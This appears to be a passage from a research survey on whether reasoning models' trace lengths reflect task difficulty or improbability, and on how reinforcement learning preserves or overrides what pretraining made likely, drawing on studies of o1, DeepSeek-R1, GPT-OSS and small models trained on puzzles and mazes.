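In the sorting task, o1 used about as many tokens to sort the original lists in reverse alphabetical order as in alphabetical order. But when every word began with "i", it was substantially less accurate in reverse. So neither equal token counts nor equal accuracy on easy items proves that rarity has stopped mattering.

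### Why effort can differ when accuracy does not

Scores are capped at 100%, but a model can nearly always write a longer reasoning trace. If it checks its work and tries again after a mistake, it will use more tokens on a task where it makes more mistakes, but its score won't necessarily be lower.

In the invented example below, a model decodes a message, checks the result and starts again if the result looks wrong. It makes at most five attempts and gives the last one if it has accepted none. It never accepts a wrong result, but it may reject a right one because the message is strange.

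| Invented case | Chance that an attempt is right | Chance of accepting a right result | Final accuracy | Average attempts | Median attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common cipher, ordinary message | 90% | 100% | Over 99.9% | 1.1 | 1 |
| Rare cipher, ordinary message | 70% | 100% | 99.8% | 1.4 | 1 |
| Common cipher, strange message | 90% | 50% | 99.1% | 2.1 | 2 |

A test with 100 messages would probably show no clear difference in accuracy between these cases. But if every attempt uses the same number of tokens, the rare cipher takes about 28% more tokens than the first case, and the strange message takes about 90% more.

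The two increases have different causes. The rare cipher makes the right answer harder to produce, while the strange message makes a model slower to accept the right answer after producing it. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 kept rechecking their results on nonsense texts because the results were not English, so they seem to have had the second problem. o1's reasoning was hidden, so outsiders can't tell which problem it had.

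The last column matters because McCoy and colleagues reported medians. In the first two cases, the median is one attempt, so it doesn't reflect the extra retries. The large gaps in o1's medians suggest that its typical trace was longer on the two rare tasks, not just that a few traces were unusually long. The three pairs with similar medians could still have differed in their averages.

### Trace length and human response times

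Reasoning traces get longer on problems that people find harder, as well as on improbable tasks and answers, so their length is not a simple measure of probability effects.

*The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, by de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025), compared the length of a reasoning model's traces with the time people took on the same problems. The first version covered four kinds of reasoning, and the published one covered seven. The researchers counted tokens because a model's processing time depends mostly on its hardware, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*. For both people and models, arithmetic took the least effort and the ARC puzzles took the most. In an ARC puzzle, the solver works out how one colored grid turns into another and applies the same change to a new grid.

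Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, give the main figures for DeepSeek-R1. Within a task, problems that took people longer also tended to get longer traces, with an average correlation of 0.57. When de Varda and colleagues averaged over the problems in each task, the correlation across the seven tasks was 0.97.

The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it rests on only seven points and because tasks as different as adding numbers and solving grid puzzles will differ a lot in how long they take anyone. It also has little bearing on probability effects, which are differences between two versions of one task. The first figure, a correlation of 0.57, is the relevant one. It means that human response time accounts for about a third of the variation in trace length within a task. The rest could come from chance, writing habits, or things that are hard for a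 model but not for people, which might include improbable answers.

Human response times also can't fully separate difficulty from improbability, because people are slower with unfamiliar material too. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, gave R1 garden-path sentences, which lead readers toward a likely but wrong interpretation. In "The old man the boat", for example, "man" is a verb. R1 wrote longer traces for these sentences, which people also find hard. But they are hard because the correct reading is the less likely one, so either difficulty or improbability could explain the longer traces.

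R1 was less like a person on the easy sentences that served as controls. It often wrote long, repetitive traces for those as well.

### The debate over what length measures

Critics, including Hu, raised three objections to the comparison with people. Hu and Wang summarize the exchange.

Vankov and colleagues (2026) questioned whether trace length reflects effort. They found that changing the reasoning-effort setting of GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, had almost no effect on accuracy in five of six tasks. The model also wrote long traces for simple problems such as "2 + 2 = ?". They concluded that trace length may come from templates learned in training. De Varda and colleagues replied that traces are linked to accuracy and get longer when well-established sources of difficulty increase.

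Hu argued that the text of a trace might help a model produce what comes next without faithfully describing how the model finds the answer. De Varda and colleagues replied that the length of a trace can measure how much work a problem takes even if the text is unfaithful. A person's response time can similarly measure this even if the person wrongly describes how they solved the problem.

Dujmović argued that two systems can behave alike without working alike, and compared people and reasoning models to a bird and a car. De Varda and colleagues accepted that they had not shown a shared mechanism. They claimed only that the match is real and needs explaining, perhaps by the demands of the problems.

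Only the first objection seriously weakens token counts as a test for probability effects. Comparing token counts doesn't depend on R1 reasoning like a person or describing its reasoning accurately. But if length is mostly habit, R1 could write more in one condition because it resembles problems on which the model learned to write a lot.

Hu and Wang tested this objection with two GPT-OSS models at low, medium and high effort. The average match with human times barely changed, and the correlation across six tasks was about 0.89 at every setting. They conclude that training determines how a model divides its effort among problems, while the effort setting only limits the total.

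Their evidence for that conclusion is weak. The setting barely changed the length of the arithmetic traces and changed the other traces only modestly, so there was little reason for the correlations to change. The statistical tests were also inconclusive. The Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, were between 0.41 and 0.43, which slightly favors no effect.

### When the number of steps is known

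Hu and Wang's comparison of easier and harder arithmetic problems is more useful because it shows what changes the length of a trace within a task. They compared addition with subtraction, two numbers with three, one-digit with two-digit numbers, and problems with and without carrying. They tested each contrast in digits and words, in both models, at all three settings. The harder problems got longer traces in 47 of 48 comparisons, although many of the differences were too small to be statistically reliable. Because the traces were so similar across the three settings, the 48 comparisons are closer to 16 independent ones.

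Most of these contrasts also involve frequency, since sums of two one-digit numbers are presumably more common in text than sums of three numbers or of larger ones. Carrying is a better test of difficulty because 34 + 27 and 34 + 25 look equally ordinary, but only the first requires a carry. People took reliably longer on problems with a carry when the problems were written in digits, but not when they were written in words. The larger GPT-OSS model's traces showed the same pattern, which is good evidence that trace length depends on how much work a problem requires, even when probability hardly changes.

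In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) varied the amount of work over a much wider range. They gave R1 and other models a table of trials in which up to 16 variables could be on or off. The model had to find the two variables that determined the outcome according to a logical rule. They generated 3,000 of these problems at random, so no model is likely to have learned the answers from text.

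Output length grew steadily with the number of variables and the number of trials, though some of that growth could come from copying a longer table. Outputs were also longer for problems with XOR, which gives a positive outcome when exactly one of the two variables is on, than for problems with a rule such as AND. XOR leaves the solver more possibilities to track, because a trial normally rules out only certain pairs, whereas a single positive trial under AND rules out every variable that was off. But XOR is less common in text than AND, so even this comparison doesn't hold frequency fixed.

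Length also increases with difficulty in newer models. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) describes a set of 820 original problems that require several kinds of reasoning at once. The average number of tokens rose roughly exponentially with a problem's difficulty for nearly every model tested.

But Patel and colleagues estimated difficulty from how well the models scored. If an improbable answer made a problem harder for the models, they would have rated that problem as difficult. One of their examples is the puzzle about taking a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, with added weight limits that rule out the familiar solution. The new version is both rarer and harder, so we can't tell from a longer trace whether rarity or difficulty caused the extra length.

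### Models that learned from written traces

How well length follows difficulty seems to depend on how a model learned to reason. Developers often train smaller models on the outputs of a larger reasoning model, a method called distillation. In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared six models distilled from R1 with instruction-tuned models of the same families and sizes. They also tested R1 itself and DeepSeek's assistant V3. They prompted the instruction-tuned models and V3 to think step by step.

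| Models | Training | Average correlation with human times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Assistant | 0.56 |
| Six smaller assistants | Instruction tuning | 0.53 |
| Six distilled models | Training on R1's outputs | 0.34 |

The distilled models were more accurate than the smaller assistants, at 90% compared with about 86%, but their trace length was a worse predictor of how long people took. Hu and colleagues argue that the distilled models copied the length of R1's reasoning without learning when that length was useful. Distillation gives every token of an example equal weight, whether it is part of a crucial step or filler, while reinforcement learning reinforces long traces if they lead to right answers.

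Hu and colleagues also report that distillation multiplied the number of tokens the models used per correct answer by about 2.44, regardless of the task. This uniform increase can't by itself explain the weaker match with people, because making every trace 2.44 times as long would keep their relative lengths the same and leave the correlation unchanged. Distillation must also have changed how the models divided tokens among individual problems.

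The contrast is less clear because R1 was itself tuned on about 600,000 reasoning examples before its last round of reinforcement learning, as Marjanović and colleagues describe. R1 is also far larger than the distilled models, though size can't explain why the distilled models did worse than assistants of the same size.

The table also shows that a model doesn't need this kind of reinforcement learning for its output to get longer on harder problems. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, found something similar when people and models read the beginning and end of a short story and chose which of two explanations fit better. After controlling for question length, the correlation between output length and human times ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 in seven reasoning models and was 0.20 in V3. R1's correlation was 0.33, and the difference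 between it and V3 was small enough that it could be due to chance.

Arthur chose this task because the form of a question doesn't show how hard it is, so a model can't write more only for problems that look complicated. But choosing the more plausible explanation means judging what is likely, and a question is hard when the two explanations are about equally plausible or when the right one is less expected. The task is therefore a good test of the link between trace length and human effort, but it can't separate difficulty from improbability.

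#### Traces for mazes

The best evidence that unfamiliarity can disrupt trace length comes from a much smaller model. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) trained a network from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Its training examples included the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, so the researchers knew exactly how long each trace should be.

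A* scores each cell by adding the number of moves needed to reach it to an estimate of the number still to go, and explores the cell with the lowest score first. For example, it explores a cell that takes 5 moves to reach and is about 8 moves from the goal (a score of 13) before a cell with a score of 15. The training traces recorded each cell that A* added to its list of cells to explore and each one it explored, so a maze that takes more of these operations has a proportionally longer trace.

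Palod and colleagues trained the network on 500,000 mazes generated with Wilson's algorithm. The network found a correct path in 80% of new mazes of the same type, and the length of its traces roughly followed the length of the true ones. On mazes from a very different generator, the two lengths had no visible relationship.

The network did worst on grids with no walls, solving only 5 of 100. On some of the easiest, it kept writing until it reached the limit of about 32,000 tokens. An empty grid is trivial for a person, but it looks nothing like a maze full of corridors, so it can be hard for a network that has never practiced on one.

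Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length depends on how far a problem is from the training data, not on how complex it is. Their results support a narrower claim, that length stopped tracking difficulty when the mazes were unfamiliar. If length measured distance from the training data, traces should have become steadily longer as the mazes became less familiar. Instead, the lengths varied widely, and some traces were too short.

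The network was also trained without reinforcement learning. It learned only to continue example traces, so nothing in its training rewarded it for reaching the goal or for stopping once it had. In this respect it resembles the distilled models more than R1 or o1. The maze results show what imitation alone can produce, but they don't show that the length of o1's traces would also fail to track difficulty.

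### Other causes of long traces

Some traces are long because the answer is long. In Shojaee and colleagues' study, for instance, models had to list every move in Tower of Hanoi. Long questions have a similar effect. In Arthur's experiment, question length correlated with human response time (0.67), so a comparison that ignored it would have measured mostly reading time.

The way a model divides text into tokens can also make one reasoning trace longer than another. A common word is often one token, while a rare or invented one may take three or four. Suppose an ordinary message takes 12 tokens and a strange one with the same number of letters takes 20. A model that copies the message five times while decoding it will use 40 more tokens on the strange one without taking any extra steps. The difference reflects how common the words are, but it isn't evidence that the strange message was harder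 to decode.

Overthinking is another common cause of long traces. Marjanović and colleagues found that R1 often returned to approaches it had already tried, which they call rumination. On each math problem, R1 was most accurate when its trace fell within a certain range of lengths, and much less accurate when the trace was longer. A long trace may therefore be a sign that the model is repeating itself.

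Models can also keep writing after they have settled on an answer. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* describes experiments with probes, small classifiers that predict a model's final answer from its internal activity. The probes often identified the answer well before the trace ended, and stopping there cut token use by up to 68% with little loss of accuracy. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) mentions a study in which removing half of the reasoning barely reduced performance.

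Some of this extra text could still be a probability effect. If a model finds the right answer equally fast in two conditions but spends longer rechecking an answer that looks strange, the whole difference in trace length will come after the model has found the answer. Probes could help locate this difference by separating the search for an answer from the checking.

Even a detail of the prompt can change how much a model writes or how much it costs to run. Marjanović and colleagues found that R1 wrote much more about moral and cultural questions in English than in Chinese. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about three times as much to run on a series of choices when the prompt included a default option. The added text may have given the model more to evaluate.

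Models differ so much that their raw token counts are not comparable. *OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025) recorded accuracy and output length on 200 problems in math, science and coding. The figures below come from a later version of the benchmark, which covers models from 2026.

| Model and setting | Accuracy | Average output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, medium | 82.0% | 3,177 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, maximum | 82.5% | 83,585 |
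| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.0% | 7,481 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.5% | 28,582 |
| GPT-5.5, medium | 86.0% | 4,692 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 90.0% | 13,271 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash used 26 times as many tokens as GPT-5.4 for almost the same accuracy. Du and colleagues chose problems on which models differed widely in length, so the gap would probably be smaller on a random sample. Differences in how the models divide text into tokens can't explain the gap, because several common methods gave counts within 10% of each other on the same output. A newer model that uses fewer tokens on unlikely answers than o1 did might therefore just use fewer tokens on everything.

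GPT-5.5's two rows show that changing the effort setting can nearly triple the length. A token limit shortens the output and can hide a difference in length, much as a ceiling hides a difference in accuracy. If a model reaches the limit on most of the unlikely messages, the token count will understate how much more it would have written for them than for likely ones. Asking for a certain length in the prompt isn't reliable either, since R1 often failed to keep to the token budgets that Marjanović and colleagues gave it.

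The length of a single trace is also noisy. When Arthur ran GPT-OSS-20B on each question 25 times at its recommended temperature and averaged the trace lengths, their correlation with human times rose from 0.41 to 0.55. One long trace is therefore weak evidence, and a test based on token counts needs many items or repeated runs.

A short trace doesn't always mean the model did little reasoning. As Arthur notes, a model can reason entirely through its internal activity.

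### When a token gap is evidence of improbability

A difference in reasoning length is good evidence of a probability effect when the same model, at the same setting, writes more tokens for the less probable of two problems that take the same steps. The questions and answers should also have about the same number of tokens. Comparisons between models, or between benchmark questions that happen to differ in how familiar they look, rarely meet these conditions.

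o1's results on output probability come close. The least likely sentences contain the same words as the medium-probability ones in a different order, so the two sets should have nearly the same number of tokens, even in cipher. Odd tokenization could explain very little of a gap between those two sets. It could explain more of the gap between the least likely and the likeliest sentences, which is the one they describe. Comparing only the messages that o1 decoded correctly would also help, because it would show whether o1 spent more effort on unlikely answers even when it succeeded.

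The acronym result is harder to interpret. The answers are equally long and o1 got nearly all of them right, so neither answer length nor failed attempts can explain the extra tokens. But a model may be able to name a word's first letter immediately and have to spell the word out to find the second. That extra step could be inherent to the task, or the model could need it because it has had much more practice with first letters.

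Rot-12 provides the strongest evidence, because difficulty predicts the opposite result. A model that counts along the alphabet counts 13 places per letter in rot-13 but only 12 in rot-12. If trace length depended only on the number of steps, rot-12 should have taken slightly fewer tokens, but o1 used far more. The symmetry of rot-13 is another possible explanation, since a model decoding it never has to work out which way to count. Comparing other common and rare shifts would test this, such as a shift of 3, which is common, and a shift of 2, which is rarer and takes fewer steps. If a model still wrote more for the shift of 2, neither difficulty nor symmetry could explain it.

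## Why might reinforcement learning keep or weaken what pretraining made likely?

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers can override a preference from pretraining, but usually only if the model already produces the right answer sometimes. If the right answer is too rare, training may never reward it and can make it even rarer.

Pretraining can affect the outcome of reinforcement learning in two ways. Some training recipes penalize a model for moving away from its base model, which makes the base model's probabilities part of the training objective. With or without this penalty, the model learns from its own attempts, which at first are whatever the base model was likely to write.

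The clearest evidence comes from small models on artificial tasks, where researchers controlled the pretraining data. Evidence from larger models is more realistic but harder to interpret, and researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives those models new abilities.

### The penalty for leaving the base model

Let π0(y|x) be the probability that the base model gives output y to question x, and π(y|x) the probability after further training. With a penalty, training tries to maximize

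average reward − β × KL(π, π0)

The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π/π0) over the trained model's outputs. It is zero when the two models are identical, and it grows as the trained model produces more outputs that are unlikely under the base model. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

At the best possible set of probabilities, moving a little probability from one output to another can't improve the total. This is true only if r − β log(π/π0), where r is the reward, has the same value for every output. Rearranging, as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) does in a few lines, gives

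π*(y|x) = π0(y|x) × exp(r/β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The base probability is still there as a factor. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret it as a prior and the reward term as evidence, so the formula has the same structure as the Bayesian argument for base models.

Suppose the reward is 1 for the right answer and 0 for anything else, and β is 0.1. The reward term multiplies the right answer's probability by exp(10), or about 22,000, before the probabilities are rescaled. If the base model gave the right answer a probability of 0.01, its weight becomes about 220, against 0.99 for all the wrong answers together, so the trained model would be right 99.6% of the time. If the base probability was one in a million, the weight becomes 0.022 against almost 1, so the trained model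 would be right about 2% of the time.

| Base probability of the right answer | Probability at the optimum, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 68.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 18.1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.2% |

The base probability here is the total probability of all outputs that end in the right answer, whatever reasoning comes before it. These outputs all earn the same reward, so the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and leaves their relative odds unchanged. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that as β shrinks toward zero, the optimum approaches the base model restricted to its correct outputs. On a task with one right answer, base probabilities would then no longer affect accuracy, but they would still determine which correct line of reasoning the model tends to write.

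The results depend heavily on β, the strength of the penalty. A value of 0.1 makes the arithmetic easy, but *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.04 as an example of a common value. At 0.04 the multiplier is about 72 billion. If training reached the optimum, even a correct answer that started with a probability of one in a million would end up above 99.9%, so a penalty of ordinary strength would do little to keep a wrong answer likely.

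Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analyzes group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method DeepSeek used to train R1. With a penalty for moving away from the base model, the success rate settles at a level that depends on the base model's success rate and always exceeds it. This result was derived for an idealized sequence of updates, not measured on a trained model, and real training may stop far short of that level.

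Many current training recipes drop the penalty. For example, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues left it out "to avoid constraining model learning". But *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes a penalty of this kind as part of most practical methods.

Without the penalty, the training goal no longer depends on the base model's probabilities, so it gives no advantage to a likely answer over an unlikely one. As Dymetman points out, any model that is always correct then scores equally well, even if it writes the same correct solution every time. But training still starts from the base model, and what that model writes determines what can be rewarded.

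### Learning from groups of attempts

GRPO gives each of the model's attempts at a question a score, its advantage, which compares its reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If one attempt in a group of four is right, it gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each of the three wrong ones gets about −0.58. If all four are wrong or all four are right, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) describes the all-wrong case as a fundamental limitation of the approach, because training stalls when the model can't find a correct solution.

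If each attempt succeeds with probability q, a group of N attempts contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N. A hypothetical base model succeeds in half of its attempts at rot-13 messages and one in 1,000 of its attempts at rot-12 messages. With 16 attempts per message, it would decode nearly every rot-13 message at least once, but only about one rot-12 message in 63. The reward is the same for both ciphers, but the model would get far more useful practice on rot-13, the more common one. The same could happen with likely and unlikely messages in a single cipher.

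This early disadvantage may not last. If practice on rot-13 improves a procedure that also works for rot-12, the model will succeed on rot-12 more often and then earn rewards there too. But if practice only improves its memory for particular words in rot-13, it won't get better at rot-12. Either outcome is plausible, because GPT-4 seemed to use both a procedure and memory for particular words when it decoded rot-13.

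### A test with a known prior

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues measured how reinforcement learning changes a learned preference in small language models that they trained entirely on records of a puzzle game. Most of the models had 10.7 million parameters. The researchers wrote all the training data, so they knew exactly what pretraining had made likely.

In the game, a player tries to get past obstacles, such as a locked chest, by choosing between two tools, such as a key and a hammer. Normally the key works 80% of the time and the hammer never works. In some games, however, the lock has changed and only the hammer works. A failed attempt produces the word "nothing" in either case, so the player can't tell bad luck from a changed lock.

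Suppose 5% of locks have changed. By Bayes' rule, the chance that this lock is one of them rises to 21% after the key fails once, 57% after it fails twice and 87% after it fails three times. The hammer becomes the better choice when that chance reaches about 44%, so it is best to try the key twice and then switch to the hammer.

The player in the training games instead switched with a probability equal to its belief that the lock had changed, and the models learned to do almost exactly the same. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues then applied GRPO without a penalty and gave a reward for leaving the room within a step limit.

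| Situation | Better tool | Chance of choosing the hammer, base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of locks change, one failure | Key | 22% | 10% |
| 5% of locks change, two failures | Hammer | 56% | 77% |
| 30% of locks change, one failure | Hammer | 67% | 84% |

Training moved choices toward the better tool, whether or not that was the key, even though the key earned most of the rewards and this might have strengthened the habit of using it. Training closed between 74% and 95% of the gap in reward between the base models and the best possible player.

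The outcome changed when the right move was rare. The researchers mixed in games by a second player, who kept using the key until it had failed four times, so the models saw switches after two failures less often. When the switch appeared in one in 23 decisions made after two failures, the models learned it in nine of ten training runs with groups of four attempts. When it appeared in one in 232 or less often, they learned it in none of 90 runs. In those 90 runs, training cut the hammer's already small probability by a quarter to a half, because the key kept earning rewards and the models hardly ever tried the hammer.

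#### Counting successful groups

Before training began, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues used the base model to calculate how many groups should contain at least one attempt that switches and wins. They could predict which runs would learn the switch from this number. The chance of learning it was 10% with about 10 expected successful groups, 50% with about 35, and 90% with about 80.

A standard run had 102,400 attempts, or 25,600 groups of four. The table shows what the count would be if an attempt had the same chance of success on every problem. The last column comes from the curve the researchers fitted to 400 runs.

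| Success rate per attempt | Expected successful groups | Chance of learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,009 | Over 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 102 | 97% |
| 1 in 3,000 | 34 | 48% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | Under 1% |

The model will almost certainly learn the right move if it makes that move in one of every 1,000 attempts, but probably won't if it does so in one of every 10,000. An ordinary accuracy test with 100 questions would most likely produce a score of zero in both cases.

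But these limits depend on the amount of training. No run had learned the switch that occurred once in 232 decisions, but 15 of 20 runs learned it when given four or eight times as many attempts. By the same calculation, a switch ten times rarer would need about 40 times the original number of attempts to have an even chance of being learned.

How the attempts are grouped also matters. With the same total of 102,400 attempts, nine of ten runs learned the switch in groups of four, but only one of ten did in groups of 256. The larger groups covered only 400 problems, so if 5% of the locks had changed, the hammer could win on only about 20 of them. When those 400 problems were shown eight times each, all ten runs learned the switch.

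Most runs learned to switch tools for every kind of obstacle or for none. Of 210 runs, 53 learned it for all nine obstacles tested, 138 for none, and 19 for some. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one obstacle during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. It had apparently learned a general rule of trying the other tool after a failure, so rewards for one obstacle helped with the rest. Training on common cases can therefore improve performance on rare ones that depend on the same skill.

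The figure of 35 groups applies to this game and this training recipe. A lower learning rate multiplied the number needed by two or three, and a strong KL penalty multiplied it by about 1.5. Increasing the model's size from 1.3 million to 85 million parameters made no detectable difference, but even the largest model is tiny, and the game's language has only 108 tokens.

### How rare is too rare?

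Other experiments with small models also find that reinforcement learning can make a rare solution common, provided the model can find it. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2026) trained models to give the product of a row of numbers, each +1 or −1. Some training examples gave only the answer, while others also wrote out the running product after each number, which is much easier for a network to learn.

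When the task used 50 numbers and a quarter of the training examples had long solutions, a model trained on next-word prediction wrote long solutions about a quarter of the time. Its long solutions were right, while its short ones were guesses that were right half the time. At temperature 0, the model always gave the more common short answer and so did no better than chance. After a brief period of reinforcement learning, it wrote long solutions and was right every time.

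This happens so fast because the advantage of long solutions compounds. Suppose each round of training copies the model's correct outputs, and all the long solutions pass the check but only half of the short ones do. The odds of a long solution then double every round, so its share rises from 25% to 40%, 57% and 73%. A long solution that began at one in 1,000 would become the more common one after about ten rounds. In a simplified version of the task, Tsilivis and colleagues proved that the method works as long as the share of long solutions isn't exponentially small in the number of inputs.

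Training on rewards can reverse what pretraining made likely when a rare method is more reliable than the common one. This assumes the model has already learned the rare method.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested how much exposure in pretraining a model needs. They trained models with 100 million parameters on arithmetic problems that could be presented as different stories, such as one about zoo animals or one about teachers in a school. Pretraining covered one kind of story in problems with 2 to 20 operations. A second kind appeared only in the simplest problems, with two operations, and the researchers varied the number of these problems. Reinforcement learning then used both kinds equally.

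Reinforcement learning failed to extend the model's skill to the second story when that story made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data. When easy material from the story made up 1%, reinforcement learning had enough to build on, and the trained model could solve even problems with 20 operations there, given 128 attempts.

The 1% figure can't be a general threshold. Rot-12 surely makes up far less than 0.1% of Internet text, yet o1 decoded likely messages in rot-12 about as well as in rot-13. The absolute amount of exposure may matter more than the share. The models behind the 1% figure saw 10 billion tokens in pretraining, so 0.1% is about 10 million if the share is measured in tokens. The same share of Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens would be 5.9 billion. A large model also has many related skills to draw on, unlike a model trained only on stories about zoos and schools.

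Reinforcement learning may also fail to teach a model to combine steps it already knows. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, taught three small pretrained models two operations on five-digit strings. One moved the first digit to the end, and the other added three to the first digit. The models performed each operation almost perfectly. When asked to combine them in sequences, none solved any of 150 test problems in 64 attempts each. Reinforcement learning did not improve two of the three models.

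The third, Google's Gemma 3, went from zero to 48% accuracy on the first attempt. To find out why, Qu checked the training logs and found that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once before reinforcement learning began. Brief supervised training on 100 combined problems also made a large difference for one of the other models, giving it 6% accuracy, which reinforcement learning then raised to 45%.

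Qu's results suggest that a test score of zero doesn't show whether a rare task is out of reach. They also suggest that giving the model a few worked examples of the task before rewarding it could help. Many developers already train on reasoning examples between pretraining and reinforcement learning, so some tasks that are rare on the web may be common in a reasoning model's training.

### Which patterns does training amplify?

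When a base model has several ways to reach right answers, reinforcement learning tends to make it settle on one. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on math problems with solutions from three datasets. Two had solutions written as computer code in different styles, and the third had solutions in ordinary language, so the researchers could see which dataset each of the model's answers resembled.

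During reinforcement learning on grade-school word problems, models quickly began to answer almost entirely in one format, and their accuracy rose most during this change. The format wasn't always the one the base model used most. One model with 150 million parameters initially wrote 62% of its solutions in one code style and 28% in another, but ended up using the second, which was more accurate.

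Reinforcement learning didn't always favor the most accurate format either. When the researchers doubled the amount of the first code style in pretraining, the base model wrote the formats in about the same proportions as before, but reinforcement learning now pushed it toward the first style, and its accuracy dropped. Reinforcement learning pushed a larger model, with a billion parameters, toward ordinary language, although this was its least common format at the start and was less accurate than the second code style.

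Zhao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning amplifies patterns from pretraining. This is consistent with their results, in which every format the models ended up with came from the pretraining data. But accuracy, model size and the composition of the data all affected which format that was, so the results don't show that reinforcement learning always favors the most common one.

Training also did more than select a format. The billion-parameter models were trained only on the grade-school problems, but they also improved on a harder set of competition problems, where one model's score rose from 33.4% to 43.6%.

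### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Researchers can't vary the pretraining of larger models so freely, so they usually compare a base model with the same model after reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues did this for open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on math, coding and visual problems. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts was right.

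The models trained by reinforcement learning did better than the base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva math benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, reinforcement learning raised single-attempt accuracy on the training questions from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share of questions the model could solve in 256 attempts.

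Yue and colleagues conclude that the training made models better at finding solutions they could already write but taught them no fundamentally new ones. They add that the base models would have been likely to write most of the trained models' solutions, although they checked this on only two problems.

Their results on individual problems resemble what happened to the hammer in the puzzle game. After reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter model solved more of the Minerva problems nearly every time, but there were also more that it never solved. Fewer problems were solved only occasionally, as some of these rare successes became reliable and others disappeared.

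One objection is that a model given many attempts may guess the right answer. Answers on the AIME math exam are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have about a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. The base model had produced valid reasoning at least once for 24 of the 25 hardest grade-school math problems it solved. Guessing can't explain those results, and it is very unlikely to work on coding problems, where a program has to pass a set of tests.

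A more serious limitation is that the training runs were small. Yue and colleagues mostly used eight attempts per question, and raising this to 32 improved pass@k slightly. They left open whether much more training would let the trained models overtake their base models at large k. Judging by the count from the puzzle game, a bigger budget could let training reinforce solutions that the base model very rarely finds. Results from early 2025 on open models are therefore weak evidence about the limits of today's largest training runs.

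Several replies argue that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on the task. In the arithmetic experiments of Zhang, Neubig and Yue, reinforcement learning on problems like those in pretraining improved accuracy on the first attempt, but not the chance of solving a problem at least once in 128 attempts. Training on slightly harder problems, which the base model could only sometimes solve, improved both measures and helped with even harder problems. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Yue and colleagues found no gain over many attempts because pretraining already covers ordinary math and coding well.

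Qu describes two other results that suggest reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what its base model can do. Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught models individual functions and found that reinforcement learning could then teach them to combine the functions in ways they had not seen. Bansal and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to models that were still partway through pretraining and found gains even when the models were allowed many attempts at each problem, whereas the usual sequence of supervised tuning followed by reinforcement learning mostly made the output less varied. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise holds that a model can surpass its base model if the training problems come in the right sequence.

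Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an ability. Suppose a base model decodes one rot-12 message in 200. Given 256 attempts at a message, it would succeed at least once about 72% of the time, so by pass@256 it can already do the task. If reinforcement learning raised its first-attempt accuracy to 95%, Yue and colleagues would say it had learned nothing fundamentally new, even though training would have removed almost all of its disadvantage on this rare cipher, and with it most of the probability effect.

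#### Changes in a few tokens

"Raising the odds of existing solutions" could also mean that training only makes a base model's most likely outputs more likely. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* by sharpening a base model's distribution without training. Their sampling method in effect raises each output's probability to the fourth power, which gives more weight to outputs that were already likely.

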